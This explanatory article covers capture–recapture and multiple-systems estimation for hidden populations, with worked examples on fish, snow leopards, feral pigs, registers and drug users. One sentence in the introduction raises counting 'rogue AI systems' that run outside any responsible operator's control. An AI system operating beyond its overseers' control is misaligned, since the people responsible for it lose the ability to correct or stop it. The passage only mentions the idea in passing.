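# Capture–recapture and multiple-systems estimation of hidden populations

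## Estimating a total from the overlap of two samples

Capture–recapture is a statistical method for estimating the size of a population that nobody can count in full. It uses the overlap between two or more incomplete samples, meaning the individuals who appear in more than one of them. With three or more samples, the method is usually called multiple-systems estimation. Ecologists developed capture–recapture for fish, birds and mammals. The US National Academies note that researchers have since used it to count homeless people and to correct censuses that missed members of minorities. Others have applied it to drug users, war deaths, victims of modern slavery and malicious websites. It is an open question whether it could also count rogue AI systems, meaning those that run outside the control of any responsible operator.

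The target population is the set of individuals whose number someone wants to know. A list is any incomplete record of that population, such as a night's trapping, a police file or a hospital register.

### The basic formula

Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, clips a fin on each and puts them back. Some days later, when the fish have mixed, the biologist catches 80 fish. If 75 of them have a clipped fin, the first catch must have taken nearly every fish in the lake. If only 2 do, the lake holds many fish that the first catch missed.

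To turn this into a number, write n₁ for the size of the first sample, n₂ for the size of the second, m for the number of individuals in both, and N for the unknown total. The marked share of the second catch should be close to the marked share of the whole lake:

m / n₂ ≈ n₁ / N

Rearranging gives the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, where the hat on N marks an estimate:

N̂ = n₁ × n₂ / m

If 20 of the 80 fish in the second catch are marked, the marked share is a quarter. The 100 marked fish should then be about a quarter of all the fish in the lake, so the estimated total is N̂ = 100 × 80 / 20 = 400.

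The total can also be estimated from the share of marked fish that were recaptured. The second catch found 20 of the 100 marked fish, so it took about a fifth of the fish available, and 80 is a fifth of 400. The two fractions, a quarter and a fifth, estimate the capture probability on each occasion, which is the chance that a given fish ends up in that catch. The two samples are interchangeable in the formula, so their order doesn't matter. This is useful when the samples are two office files that clerks filled over the same year.

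*The Petersen-Estimator (and much more) for Two-Sample Capture-Recapture Studies* (Schwarz, 2025), a manual for fisheries scientists, uses brown trout in Rödli Tarn, a small Norwegian lake, as an example. Knut Dahl clipped the fins of 109 trout and spread them around the lake to help them mix. A later catch of 177 trout included 57 with clipped fins. The formula gives 109 × 177 / 57, or about 338 trout, of which Dahl had handled 229.

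### The empty cell

The fish in the first example fall into four groups, which fit in a two-by-two table.

| | On list 2 | Not on list 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On list 1 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Not on list 1 | 60 | 240 (estimated) | 300 |
| Total | 80 | 320 | 400 |

Each group has a capture history, a string with a 1 for each list its members are on and a 0 for each list they are not on. The 20 fish caught twice have the history 11, the 80 caught only the first time have 10, and the 60 caught only the second time have 01. The remaining fish have the history 00. They were never caught, so the number in their cell of the table has to be estimated.

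If x₁₁, x₁₀, x₀₁ and x₀₀ stand for the four counts, the Lincoln–Petersen estimator amounts to this rule for the last of them, as *On the Population Size Estimation from Dual-record System* (2015) sets out:

x̂₀₀ = x₁₀ × x₀₁ / x₁₁ = 80 × 60 / 20 = 240

The second catch contained 20 marked fish and 60 unmarked ones, a ratio of one to three. If that catch was representative of the lake, the fish it missed should have the same ratio. It missed 80 marked fish, so it should have missed 240 unmarked ones.

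The biologist has seen 160 different fish. The estimate of another 240 depends entirely on the assumption that the ratio in one row also holds in the other. If the fish behaved differently, a lake with 10 unseen fish, or 5,000, could have produced the same three observed counts. The counts cannot show whether the assumption is wrong, because the method uses all three to estimate three unknowns (the total and the two capture probabilities), which leaves no data for a check.

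In studies of people the empty cell is often the largest. *Alzheimer's disease*, a study of the Alpes-Maritimes in southern France, compared a national database of Alzheimer's patients with health insurance records for 2010–2011. It found 856 patients in both, 1,738 only in the database and 2,968 only in the insurance records. To these 5,562 known patients the formula adds an estimated 6,026 unknown ones, for a total of 11,588, more than half of them recorded in neither source. The study justifies this estimate by arguing that the two systems exchange no information, so presence in one is probably unrelated to presence in the other. That argument is reasonable, but it concerns how the records were created, and the estimate of 6,026 is only as reliable as the argument.

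### Chapman's correction and the trouble with small overlaps

The simple formula tends to overestimate the total when samples are small. If the biologist fished the same 400-fish lake again, m would vary a little above or below 20 by chance, and the resulting errors don't cancel. An overlap of 15 would give 533 fish, 133 too many, while an overlap of 25 would give 320, only 80 too few.

In 1951 the statistician D. G. Chapman proposed a correction that removes most of this bias:

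N̂ = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

In effect it adds one imaginary fish to the overlap, runs the simple formula and takes the fish out again. For the lake it gives 101 × 81 / 21 − 1, or about 389. The correction comes with an estimate of its own variance:

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / [(m + 1)²(m + 2)]

Here the variance is 101 × 81 × 80 × 60 / (21² × 22), about 4,048. Its square root, about 64, is the standard error, a measure of how far chance alone typically moves the estimate. The usual 95 percent interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from 264 to 513. Schwarz advises against this interval because the estimates have a long tail on the high side and because an estimate that is too low also has a standard error that is too small. Calculating the interval on the logarithm of N̂ and converting back gives 282 to 536, which extends further above the estimate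 than below it, in line with the long tail.

The same two formulas work on things that nobody can tag. In *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), a keyword search flagged 49 of 2,000 prediction markets, a semantic search flagged 56, and 30 were on both lists. Chapman's formula puts the total at about 91, with a standard error of about 7. This estimate is much more precise than the one for the lake because each search found more than half of what the other found. It would be too low if the two searches tend to pick out the same markets, so the paper uses it only to diagnose how its searches fail, not as a count.

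Precision falls quickly as the overlap shrinks. In the next table, the two catches stay at 100 and 80 fish, and only the number of marked fish in the second catch changes.

| Overlap (m) | Simple formula | Chapman's formula | Standard error (Chapman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 200 | 199 | 17 |
| 20 | 400 | 389 | 64 |
| 10 | 800 | 743 | 188 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 1,363 | 481 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 2,726 | 1,318 |
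| 1 | 8,000 | 4,090 | 2,309 |
| 0 | infinite | 8,180 | 5,720 |

Near the bottom of the table, one fish more or less in the overlap changes the estimate by thousands. With no overlap at all, the simple formula divides by zero. Chapman's formula still gives an estimate, but it mostly reflects the imaginary fish added to the counts. Schwarz describes another approach, which is to find the population sizes that would make an overlap of zero unsurprising, but considers it too imprecise to be of much practical use. For catches of 100 and 80, it gives a range from roughly 2,300 fish to roughly 316,000. An overlap of zero therefore rules out a small population but gives almost no information about how large the population is.

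In simulation, estimates vary less when there are more recaptures. *Estimating Abundance in Animal and Plant Populations*, part of an ecology textbook, describes a simulation in which a computer drew 500 second samples from a population of 1,000 animals, 400 of them marked. When each sample held 50 animals, about 20 of them recaptures, all but 13 of the 500 estimates lay between 705 and 1,570. When each held 400 animals, about 160 of them recaptures, all but 22 lay between 910 and 1,105.

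A common recommendation is to have more than seven recaptures, but that only makes the remaining bias of Chapman's formula negligible. A precise estimate needs many more. Schwarz's manual gives the rule of thumb that the standard error, as a fraction of the estimate, is about one divided by the square root of m, the number of recaptures. A margin of two standard errors is therefore about 50 percent of the estimate with 16 recaptures, 25 percent with 64, and 10 percent with 400.

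All of these margins of error cover only the chance variation from sampling, in a study whose assumptions hold. Schwarz states that a confidence interval leaves out the uncertainty from failed assumptions, and that virtually no real study satisfies them all.

### The four assumptions

*Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* states four assumptions for surveys of people in which an interviewer hands out a memorable object, such as a brightly coloured bracelet, instead of a tag. The same assumptions apply to samples of fish and to files of records.

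The first assumption is closure, which means that nobody enters or leaves the target population between the start of the first list and the end of the last. For animals, that means no births, deaths or migration that would affect the result.

The second requirement is correct matching. Whoever compares the lists must recognise every individual who is on both and never mistake two individuals for one. With fish, this means that no mark wears off or is overlooked. With written records, it depends on record linkage, which is deciding which entries on different lists refer to the same person.

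The third assumption, independence, means that being on one list does not change the chance of being on another. It fails, for example, if trout that have been caught and clipped learn to avoid the net.

The fourth is homogeneity, which means that all individuals have the same capture probability on a given list, though that probability may differ between lists. *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation* (2020) points out that with two lists, the probability only needs to be constant on one of them, so it can vary in the first sample if the second is truly random. The same paper states a condition that others tend to assume without mentioning, that the lists include only members of the target population and no list includes anyone more than once.

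### From French births to many lists

The reasoning is much older than fisheries science. John Graunt used something like it to estimate the population of London in 1662, and Pierre Simon Laplace later applied it to France, which registered its births but had no reliable count of its people. In *Sur les naissances, les mariages et les morts*, a memoir of 1783, Laplace proposed to count the inhabitants of a sample of parishes exactly, divide by their annual births, and multiply the country's annual births by that ratio. Earlier counts suggested a ratio of about 26 inhabitants per annual birth, which, with some 973,000 births a year, gave a population of about 25.3 million. Laplace also calculated that the sample had to cover 771,469 people for odds of a thousand to one against an error of more than half a million, and he recommended a million or more.

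The survey took place in 1802. Kuusela (2012), in *Laplace*, reports that the sampled districts, spread over 30 departments, held 2,037,615 people and had registered 215,599 births in three years. That is about 71,866 births a year, or one for every 28.352845 inhabitants. Laplace assumed one million births a year nationally and so estimated the population at 28,352,845.

Manly, McDonald and Amstrup (2005), in *Introduction to the handbook*, show that Laplace's method is the Lincoln–Petersen estimator. The million registered newborns correspond to the marked fish, the people in the sampled districts to the second catch, and the 71,866 newborns among them to the overlap. Laplace put the odds against an error of more than half a million at about 300,000 to one, but those odds account only for chance variation. The million births was a round figure, and if it was off by 2 percent, the population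 estimate was off by more than 560,000. Considering only chance variation is still the most common way to be overconfident with the method.

The estimator is now named after C. G. J. Petersen, a Danish fisheries biologist who marked plaice in the Limfjord, a Danish inlet, in the 1890s. Petersen may never have used the estimator himself, although he is usually said to have used the marks to estimate the number of plaice. Goudie and Goudie (2007), in *Who captures the marks for the Petersen estimator*, examine the claim that he never used it. They trace its modern use to the early twentieth century, when it grew out of the "fishing coefficient", a measure of how heavily a stock is fished.

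The other half of the name belongs to Frederick Lincoln of the US Bureau of Biological Survey, who wanted to know how many ducks there were in North America. Lincoln (1930), in *Calculating Waterfowl Abundance on the Basis of Banding Returns*, treated the hunters as the second sample. In the worked example, ornithologists band 5,000 ducks, and hunters shoot and report 600 of these, or 12 percent, in the next season. If hunters shot 5 million ducks in all, and these were also about 12 percent of the total, there were about 42 million ducks. The 12 percent was realistic, since of 17,449 birds banded from 1920 to 1926, hunters returned the bands of 11.94 percent in the first season. Lincoln was impressed by how little the rate varied from year to year, but it ranged from 9.08 to 15.16 percent, and over that range the same kill of 5 million would imply from 33 to 55 million ducks. Lincoln also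 knew that hunters failed to report many kills and many bands, and hoped that the two gaps would roughly balance.

Sekar and Deming (1949), in *On a Method of Estimating Birth and Death Rates*, moved the method from physical marks to written records. Official registers of births and deaths were incomplete, and so were the surveys used to check them. The All India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health, where Chandra Sekar was a professor, describes the solution as a comparison of the two systems. An event found in both the register and the survey is treated like a recaptured fish, and the formula estimates how many events both missed. Names and dates identify the matches, so no one has to be caught or tagged. This made the method usable on any human population partly recorded in two sets of files.

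The two-list estimator still required the lists to be independent. According to *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021), J. N. Darroch extended it to more than two lists in 1958 but kept the assumption that all of them were independent. Stephen Fienberg relaxed this assumption in 1972 with log-linear models, which include terms for dependence between lists. Three lists produce seven observable capture histories, such as 100 (on the first list only) and 111 (on all three), while two lists produce only three. The extra counts let a statistician estimate some of the dependence between lists, although the number of individuals on no list is still unobserved.

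## Animal populations that change during the count

In the lake example, the same 400 fish were present for both catches. Real populations may lose or gain members between catches, and the quantity the Lincoln–Petersen formula estimates depends on which happens.

Suppose half the fish die after the first catch and none arrive. If marked and unmarked fish die at the same rate, 50 of the 200 remaining fish are marked. The marked share is still a quarter, so a second catch of 80 contains about 20 marked fish and the formula still gives 400. That is how many fish there were at the first catch, but only 200 are left.

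If instead no fish die and 200 young ones grow large enough for the net, the 100 marked fish are now part of a population of 600. A catch of 60 should contain 10 marked fish. The estimate is then 100 × 60 / 10 = 600, which is correct for the day of the second catch.

The formula overestimates the population when fish both die and arrive between the two catches. If 200 of the 400 fish die and 200 newcomers replace them, the lake still holds 400 fish, but only 50 have marks, or one in eight. A second catch of 80 then contains about 10 marked fish, and the formula gives 100 × 80 / 10 = 800.

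A little algebra covers all three cases. Write φ for the share of fish that survive from the first catch to the second, and N₁ and N₂ for the population on the two days. About φn₁ marked fish are left, so their share of the population is φn₁ / N₂, and the formula gives

N̂ ≈ N₂ / φ

When a population changes between two samples, the two-sample estimate is approximately N₂/φ, where N₁ and N₂ are the population sizes at the first and second samples and φ is the fraction of the first population still present at the second. If animals are only lost between the samples, N₂ equals φN₁ and the estimate is N₁. If animals are only added, φ is 1 and the estimate is N₂. If both happen, the estimate is larger than both N₁ and N₂.

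Movement can produce the same counts. Suppose 800 deer use a small reserve, and on any day a random half of them are inside. A biologist marks 100 of the 400 deer inside on the first day. On the second day, 50 of the marked deer are among the 400 inside, and a catch of 80 includes 10 marked deer. The estimate is again 800, which this time is the correct number of deer that use the reserve. The biologist can't tell from two samples whether the reserve has 400 deer with a high death rate or 800 that come and go.

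### Short surveys and a long one

The simplest way to limit population change during a count is to keep the survey short. For *The 'Sandalwood Leopard'* (2026), researchers ran 34 pairs of cameras in a forest of 33 square kilometres in southern India for 16 consecutive days, a period chosen to limit births and deaths during the count. Shorter surveys produce fewer recaptures, and for scarce animals 16 days may yield hardly any.

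A survey of leopards in the northern Congo, *Density and Coexistence Patterns of an Apex Carnivore (Panthera pardus)* (2026), therefore used much longer periods, cutting its data to 110 days at one site and 198 at the other to satisfy closure. Tests of closure gave p-values of 0.051 and 0.054, just above the 0.05 at which researchers usually reject an assumption. These results are weak evidence of closure, especially as the sites yielded only 18 and 22 identified leopards, and a test on so few animals easily misses a real change.

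The first national census of South Africa's free-roaming cheetahs, those living outside parks and fenced reserves, took three and a half years. *First empirical census cuts SA free-roaming cheetah estimates by 70%* (Marais, 2026) reports that nearly 400 cameras took 5.2 million images and that the researchers identified 83 adults and 36 younger animals. The researchers told Mongabay that these counts of known individuals are a minimum (*South Africa's free-roaming cheetahs in steep decline, first national census finds*, 2026).

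The 83 adults counted were not necessarily all alive at the same time, so 83 may be too high even as a minimum. Seventeen of them died before the census ended, so at most 66 were alive at its close. The reported 70 percent drop also comes from comparing two different kinds of figure. In *The cheetah census that broke the illusion* (Pinnock, 2026), Marna Smit, who coordinated the project, says the earlier figure of about 300 adults was a guess by people working in the field. Mongabay describes the earlier figures as model-based estimates from smaller studies. Either way, they were meant to include animals that nobody had seen, and the new count doesn't. Smit accepts that the census missed some cheetahs but doubts that it missed many, and estimates that even half as many again would make only about 120 adults. A capture–recapture estimate would replace that judgement with a calculation based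 on how often the cameras photographed the same cheetah again.

### Repeated samples and open populations

More samples help in two ways. They add recaptures, and they can reveal that the population is changing. In 1938 Zoe Schnabel extended the two-sample formula to a series of catches in which the biologist marks every new fish before releasing it. If Mₜ is the number of marked fish in the lake just before catch t, nₜ the size of that catch and mₜ the number of marked fish in it, Schnabel's estimator is

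N̂ = (n₂M₂ + n₃M₃ + …) / (m₂ + m₃ + …)

In the closed lake of 400 fish, the second catch of 80 includes 20 marked fish. The biologist marks the other 60, so the lake now has 160 marked fish. A third catch of 100 should then include 40 of them. The estimate is (80 × 100 + 100 × 160) / (20 + 40), which is 400.

Schnabel's estimator still assumes closure, but comparing the separate catches provides a check on that assumption. If half the fish die and newcomers replace them between the second and third catches, only 80 marked fish are left, and the third catch includes about 20 of them. The third catch alone gives an estimate of 800 fish, while the second gave 400. The pooled formula gives 600, which is wrong for every date, but a biologist comparing the catches would see that the share of marked fish had not risen as expected. Animals that learn to avoid the traps would also lower that share.

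Open-population models use capture histories to estimate losses and gains instead of assuming there are none. Fewster's *A Brief Survey of Capture-Recapture* gives the example of an animal with the history 101110000000000, caught four times on the first five occasions and never on the next ten. It has probably died, but how probable that is depends on how easy it was to catch. A living animal with a 50 percent chance of being caught on each occasion would be missed ten times in a row about 0.1 percent of the time, compared with about 35 percent if the chance was 10 percent. Similarly, a long run of zeros at the beginning is evidence that an animal was born or arrived late.

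George Jolly and George Seber separately published the best-known model of this kind, the Jolly–Seber model, in 1965. It addresses the problem that made the two-sample formula fail, that nobody knows how many marked animals are still alive.

In the lake where newcomers replaced half the fish between the first two catches, the second catch contained 80 fish, 10 of them already marked. The biologist marked and released all 80. A third catch included 20 of those 80, or a quarter, and 10 fish that had been marked in the first catch but missed in the second. The third catch presumably also took a quarter of the marked fish that the second catch missed, so there were 40 of these. Adding the 10 marked fish in the second catch gives 50 marked fish alive at that time. The ordinary formula, with 50 in place of 100, gives 80 × 50 / 10 = 400, the correct total. The survival rate is 50 / 100, or one half.

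The calculation still works if more fish die before the third catch, provided that both groups die at the same rate. It gives no total for the first occasion, because no fish had a mark then, or for the last, because it needs later catches. It also can't distinguish a fish that died from one that left the lake for good. Fewster warns that the results of capture–recapture models are often sensitive to wrong assumptions about capture probability, and recommends dealing with as much of the complexity as possible in the sampling design so that a simple model is enough.

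Kenneth Pollock's robust design, from 1982, combines closed and open models. A team might trap for five consecutive nights each summer for several years. The population hardly changes within each five-night session, so the team can estimate its size with a closed model. Between summers the population is open, and recaptures from one year to the next give the survival rate. If the closed-model estimate is 400 in both summers and half the animals survived, then 200 of the second summer's animals must be new. The five nights also provide enough data for closed models that allow for unequal catchability, which the basic Jolly–Seber model does not.

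### People who leave without deregistering

The same ideas apply to people in official registers. Sweden requires anyone who settles there for at least a year to register. Few people fail to register, because they need the resulting identity number for banking and housing. People leaving the country must deregister, but they have little reason to, and many don't. The population register therefore includes people who no longer live in Sweden.

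One official approach, based on "signs of life", counts a person as present in a given year only if another register, such as an employment register, recorded them. This misses residents who did nothing that year that such a register would record. It also counts some people who have left, because registers sometimes record a person through a household or an administrative routine, without that person doing anything.

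*A capture-recapture hidden Markov model framework for register-based inference of population size* (Brown, Matechou and colleagues, 2026) treats each register in each year as a capture occasion, and combines a person's entries in all of one year's registers into a single observation. In its hidden Markov model, each person is in one of three unobserved states (present in Sweden, abroad or dead), and the state each year depends only on the state the year before. If s is the probability of surviving the year, e that of emigrating and r that of returning, a person who is present stays with probability s(1 − e) and leaves with probability se. A person abroad returns with probability sr. All three probabilities can vary with personal characteristics and from year to year. The model also gives the probability of each combination of register entries for a person in each state, including no entries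 for a resident and false entries for someone abroad.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a person was in Sweden last year, and that s is 0.99, e is 0.05 and r is 0.10. Suppose also that the chance of appearing in no register during a year is 10 percent for a resident, 80 percent for a person abroad and 100 percent for a dead person. After one year without an entry, the probability that the person is still in Sweden is about 65 percent, but a sign-of-life rule would already have removed them from the count. After two such years, the probability is about 18 percent.

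Brown and colleagues apply the model to foreign-born adults who first entered Sweden between 2003 and 2016. They designed it to run on a whole country's records because an earlier Bayesian version was too slow for that. But it follows each person from their first registration, so it estimates how many registered people remain and can't count those who never registered. This matters little in Sweden, where nearly everyone registers, but in a population that avoids officials, the people who never registered might be most of the total.

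### Where each animal lives

Wild animals rarely live in an area with boundaries as clear as a lake's. When a biologist sets cameras across part of a mountain range, some of the animals that pass them live mostly elsewhere. As with the deer, the ordinary formula estimates how many animals use the area around the cameras, but not how large that area is. To turn the total into a density, biologists used to add a strip of land around the cameras, and the estimated density depended on how wide they made the strip.

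Spatial capture–recapture builds location into the model. It gives every animal an activity centre, roughly the middle of its home range, and assumes that a camera is less likely to photograph the animal the farther away that centre is. A common choice for the probability at distance d is

p(d) = g₀ × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where g₀ is the probability for a camera right at the centre and σ measures how far the animal ranges. At distance σ the probability falls to 61 percent of g₀, and at 2σ to 14 percent. Photographs of the same animal at different cameras show how far it ranges, which determines σ. The model can then calculate, for any point on the map, how likely an animal centred there was to escape every camera, and so how many animals the cameras missed. Animals from far outside the grid hardly affect the result, so there is no need to choose the width of a strip.

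In *Comprehensive assessment of snow leopard distribution and population in the Indian Trans-Himalaya*, Raina, Mungi and colleagues (2025) used this method in Ladakh, a region of about 59,000 square kilometres in northern India. Teams first walked 6,149 kilometres of trails and found 9,525 signs of snow leopards, such as tracks and droppings. The researchers combined these signs with data on prey, terrain and climate to map 47,572 square kilometres of likely habitat.

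They then set cameras at 956 locations in seven blocks covering 8,604 square kilometres, and ran each block for at most 125 days. They criticise some earlier snow leopard surveys for pooling several years of photographs as if these came from a single period. They used a scent lure to make the animals lower their heads towards the camera, because the short fur of the forehead keeps its pattern better than the long fur of the flanks, which wind can ruffle. Software matched the patterns and biologists verified each match. After 97,313 trap nights (a trap night is one camera running for one night), the team had 26,130 images of snow leopards and identified 126 adults in them. The estimate of σ was 4.09 kilometres.

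Raina and colleagues fitted three models, which differ in how they extend the density in the blocks to the rest of the habitat.

| Assumption about density | Estimated total | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| The same everywhere | 576 | 465–713 |
| Separate for each block, then pooled | 459 | 363–580 |
| Varies with the mapped suitability of the habitat | 477 | 380–598 |

The researchers chose the third model, which gave an estimate of 477 snow leopards, because it fitted the data much better than the first. The first model's estimate is probably too high because 442 of the 956 camera locations were in Hemis National Park, which had about 2.1 snow leopards per 100 square kilometres, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 in the two Changthang blocks.

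The blocks cover only 18 percent of the habitat, so the total depends on the assumption that the map and the number of leopards are related in the same way outside the blocks as inside them. The better fit can't confirm this, because all the photographs came from the blocks. The interval of 380 to 598 depends on the same assumption. The team also couldn't determine the sex of many of the animals, so the model doesn't account for any difference in how far males and females range. Even so, the estimate of 477 is much better supported than many earlier figures for snow leopards, each of which researchers extrapolated from a single rich valley.

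### Estimating a total by removal

When the aim is to get rid of animals, there is no need to mark and release them. Removal estimation uses the fall in the catch. Suppose trappers take 60 rats from an island in one week and 30 in the next, with the same traps and the same effort. The second catch was half the first, so half the rats must have been left after the first week. The first catch therefore took half of them, and there were 120 to begin with. In general, for catches c₁ and c₂,

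N̂ = c₁² / (c₁ − c₂) = 60² / (60 − 30) = 120

So 30 rats should be left. But suppose the island also has 50 rats that never enter a trap. The catches would still be 60 and 30, followed by about 15 and 8, and the formula would still give 120, though the true number was 170. Further trapping doesn't reveal the error. Ramsey and Will (2012), in *Framework for undertaking eradication programs on insular populations of vertebrate pests*, point out that the cumulative catch levels off whether or not such rats exist, and that detecting them requires monitoring by another method alongside the removals.

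Effort is seldom constant, so biologists fit a catch-effort model, in which the chance of catching an animal in a given week rises with the number of traps or hunters. *Quantifying the success of feral cat eradication, San Nicolas Island, California* (Ramsey, Parkes and colleagues, 2010) describes a case in which later searches tested the model's prediction. By April 2010 the project had removed 57 cats, 51 of them in more than 30,000 trap nights. The team assumed that births and natural deaths were negligible over the period, and the reproductive condition of the captured females supported this. They estimated a 95 percent chance that 1 to 4 cats remained, most likely 1. The team then found and removed two more. Searchers covered another 270 kilometres on foot and cameras ran for 3,294 nights without any sign of survivors. This is one success with a small population, but the later searches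 make it fairly convincing, because cameras and searches for tracks can reveal a cat that avoids traps.

Contractors killed 5,036 feral pigs to clear the 246 square kilometres of Santa Cruz Island, off California, according to their own account, *A New Approach for Ungulate Eradication* (Macdonald and Walker 2008). Earlier annual estimates had ranged from 1,500 to more than 4,000. Fences divided the island into five zones and kept pigs from returning to cleared areas. In each zone the crew first trapped pigs, then shot them from a helicopter, and finally swept the ground twice with dogs. The helicopter crew often left a group alone if they could not kill all of it, so that no survivors would become wary.

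The two ground sweeps allow a rough removal estimate. In Zone 1, hunters killed 53 pigs in the first sweep and 12 in the second, with similar effort, which gives an estimate of 53² / 41, or about 69 pigs. They had killed 65, so about four should have been left. In Zone 5 they killed 72 and then 15, which gives about 91 pigs, again with four left. But effort there fell from 161 hunter-days to 118, and using kills per hunter-day raises the estimate to about 101 pigs, with 14 left. Hunters killed two more pigs on return visits to the best habitat in Zone 5, and the crew later caught another with a net gun.

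With so few pigs left, the managers cared more about whether any remained than about the estimated number. The crew had first proposed to release collared pigs before the ground hunt and see what share the hunters missed, but dropped the idea as slow and inefficient. Instead they relied heavily on "Judas" pigs, sterilised animals with radio collars that seek out other pigs and lead hunters to them. The last pigs killed in Zones 1 and 3 were with Judas pigs. Once a zone's Judas pigs stopped finding other pigs, the crew kept them there as "sentinels" and located each one every third day. In the four zones with full records, this monitoring lasted 5 to 11 months.

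Ramsey, Parkes and Morrison (2009), in *Quantifying eradication success*, worked out how much searching without a find would justify declaring the island free of pigs. They used the record of the hunt to estimate how the chance of detecting a pig rose with search effort, and then applied Bayes' rule. If π is the probability before a search that pigs remain, and D the probability that the search would find them if they did, then the probability that pigs remain after a search that finds nothing is

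π(1 − D) / [π(1 − D) + 1 − π]

The next table works this out for three starting beliefs and two searches.

| Belief before the search that pigs remain | After a search with D = 90% | After a search with D = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 47% | 0.9% |

An optimist and a pessimist would still disagree about whether to stop after the weaker search, but after the stronger one both would accept that the pigs are almost certainly gone. Ramsey and colleagues found the same pattern on Santa Cruz under two different stopping rules. One limited the probability that pigs remained undetected, and the other minimised the combined expected cost of further searching and of damage from stopping too soon. Under both rules, the required effort depended heavily on the prior belief unless searchers covered more than 30 kilometres per square kilometre from the air,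 or 38 on the ground. Parallel search paths at these densities would be about 33 metres apart from the air and 26 on the ground.

Landcare Research, the New Zealand institute that did this analysis, then asked for extra searches in the places that the sentinel pigs had covered poorly, which made up between 31 and 48 percent of each zone. Macdonald and Walker found this counterintuitive, because sentinels go where the habitat is good, so the gaps were mostly places where a pig was unlikely to live. Their hunters made the extra searches and also returned to the best habitat. Neither effort found any sign of pigs, nor did two aerial surveys of the whole island in early 2007. Both kinds of search were worth doing, because the value of D came largely from pigs that the hunters had found. A pig that behaved differently could have had a much lower chance of detection than the model assumed.

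Managers on Kangaroo Island in South Australia also waited before declaring success. According to ConservationBytes' *World's largest successful island-wide eradication of invasive pigs* (2026), their programme began a two-year "proof of freedom" phase in July 2024. Surveillance concentrated on high-risk areas and found no pigs or signs of them. Waiting makes surviving pigs easier to detect, because any breeding pigs the hunters missed would have had two years to multiply.

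## Lists that influence each other, and the counting of drug users

Household surveys miss many people who use heroin or crack cocaine, but drug clinics, police forces, probation offices and hospitals all keep records of some of them. The basic capture–recapture formula gives the wrong total when applied to these records, because the lists are not independent. The services often pass people on to one another. For example, a court may send someone to a clinic after an arrest, so a person on the police list becomes more likely to be on the clinic's list. A prison sentence has the opposite effect, because a prisoner can't attend an outside clinic.

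### Why two lists cannot reveal their own dependence

The usual measure of dependence between two lists is the odds ratio. Take the counts from the lake again, but as counts of people: 20 are on both lists, 80 only on list 1, 60 only on list 2, and an unknown number x₀₀ on neither. Among people on list 1, the odds of also being on list 2 are 20 to 80. Among everyone else, the odds are 60 to x₀₀. The odds ratio θ is the first of these divided by the second:

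θ = (x₁₁ / x₁₀) / (x₀₁ / x₀₀) = x₁₁x₀₀ / (x₁₀x₀₁)

If the lists are independent, θ is 1. It is above 1 if people on one list are more likely than others to be on the other list, and below 1 if they are less likely. Rearranging gives the number of people missed:

x₀₀ = θ × x₁₀x₀₁ / x₁₁

The fraction on the right is the estimate of 240 that the basic formula gives. The true number missed is θ times that.

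| Odds ratio θ | People on neither list | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 80 | 240 |
| 1 | 240 | 400 |
| 3 | 720 | 880 |

All three rows fit the observed counts of 20, 80 and 60 exactly, and longer lists don't help to choose between them. If every count were ten times larger, the basic formula would give 4,000 with a much narrower confidence interval, but the true total could still be 2,400 or 8,800.

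Referral is a common cause of dependence in records of drug users. Suppose that the 400 people are drug users, that list 1 comes from the police and list 2 from a clinic, and that the lists start out independent. The police then refer 20 of the 80 people known only to them to the clinic. These 20 were already on the police list, so the number of people on at least one list is still 160. But the overlap doubles from 20 to 40, and the clinic's list grows from 80 to 100. The formula now gives 100 × 100 / 40 = 250, although there are still 400 drug users.

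In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) call these 20 people "precaptured" and compare referral to netting some fish, setting a few aside and counting them again in the second catch. Those fish would increase the overlap without providing any information about the fish still in the lake.

### A model for three lists

A third list makes it possible to estimate some of the dependence. Suppose three lists produce these counts:

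| Capture history | 111 | 110 | 101 | 011 | 100 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 60 | 50 | 40 | unknown |

The lists name 205 different people. Fienberg's log-linear models describe the expected count for each capture history as a sum of terms. With i, j and k equal to 1 for presence on lists 1, 2 and 3 and to 0 for absence, the full model is

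log nᵢⱼₖ = u + u₁i + u₂j + u₃k + u₁₂ij + u₁₃ik + u₂₃jk + u₁₂₃ijk

For people on no list, i, j and k are all 0, so only u remains and n₀₀₀ = eᵘ. For people only on list 1, the sum is u + u₁, so u₁ measures how common it is to be on list 1 alone compared with being on no list. For people on lists 1 and 2 but not 3, the sum is u + u₁ + u₂ + u₁₂, where u₁₂ measures the dependence between those two lists. If u₁₂ is 0, the two lists are independent among people not on list 3.

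The last term, u₁₂₃, affects only people on all three lists. It allows the dependence between two lists to differ between people who are on the third list and people who are not. For example, arrest and probation may be more strongly associated among drug-clinic patients than among other drug users.

The full model has eight terms, but there are only seven counts. One term must be fixed by assumption, and the usual choice is to set u₁₂₃ to zero. The odds ratio between lists 1 and 2 is then the same for people on list 3 and for everyone else:

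n₁₁₁n₀₀₁ / (n₁₀₁n₀₁₁) = n₁₁₀n₀₀₀ / (n₁₀₀n₀₁₀)

Every count on the left is known, and on the right only n₀₀₀ is unknown. Solving for it gives

n₀₀₀ = n₁₁₁n₁₀₀n₀₁₀n₀₀₁ / (n₁₁₀n₁₀₁n₀₁₁)

In the example, this is 10 × 60 × 50 × 40 / (20 × 15 × 10) = 400, so the total is 605. The values of the other terms follow, and they are easier to interpret as multipliers than as logarithms.

| Term | What its exponential measures | Value in the example |
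|---|---|---|
| u | People on no list | 400 |
| u₁, u₂, u₃ | Odds of being on that list, for people on neither of the others | 0.15, 0.125, 0.1 |
| u₁₂, u₁₃, u₂₃ | Odds ratio between the two lists, for people not on the third | 2.67, 2.5, 2 |
| u₁₂₃ | Odds ratio for people on the third list, divided by that for people not on it | 1 (assumed) |

Multiplying the relevant values recovers each count. For the history 110, for example, 400 × 0.15 × 0.125 × 2.67 is 20.

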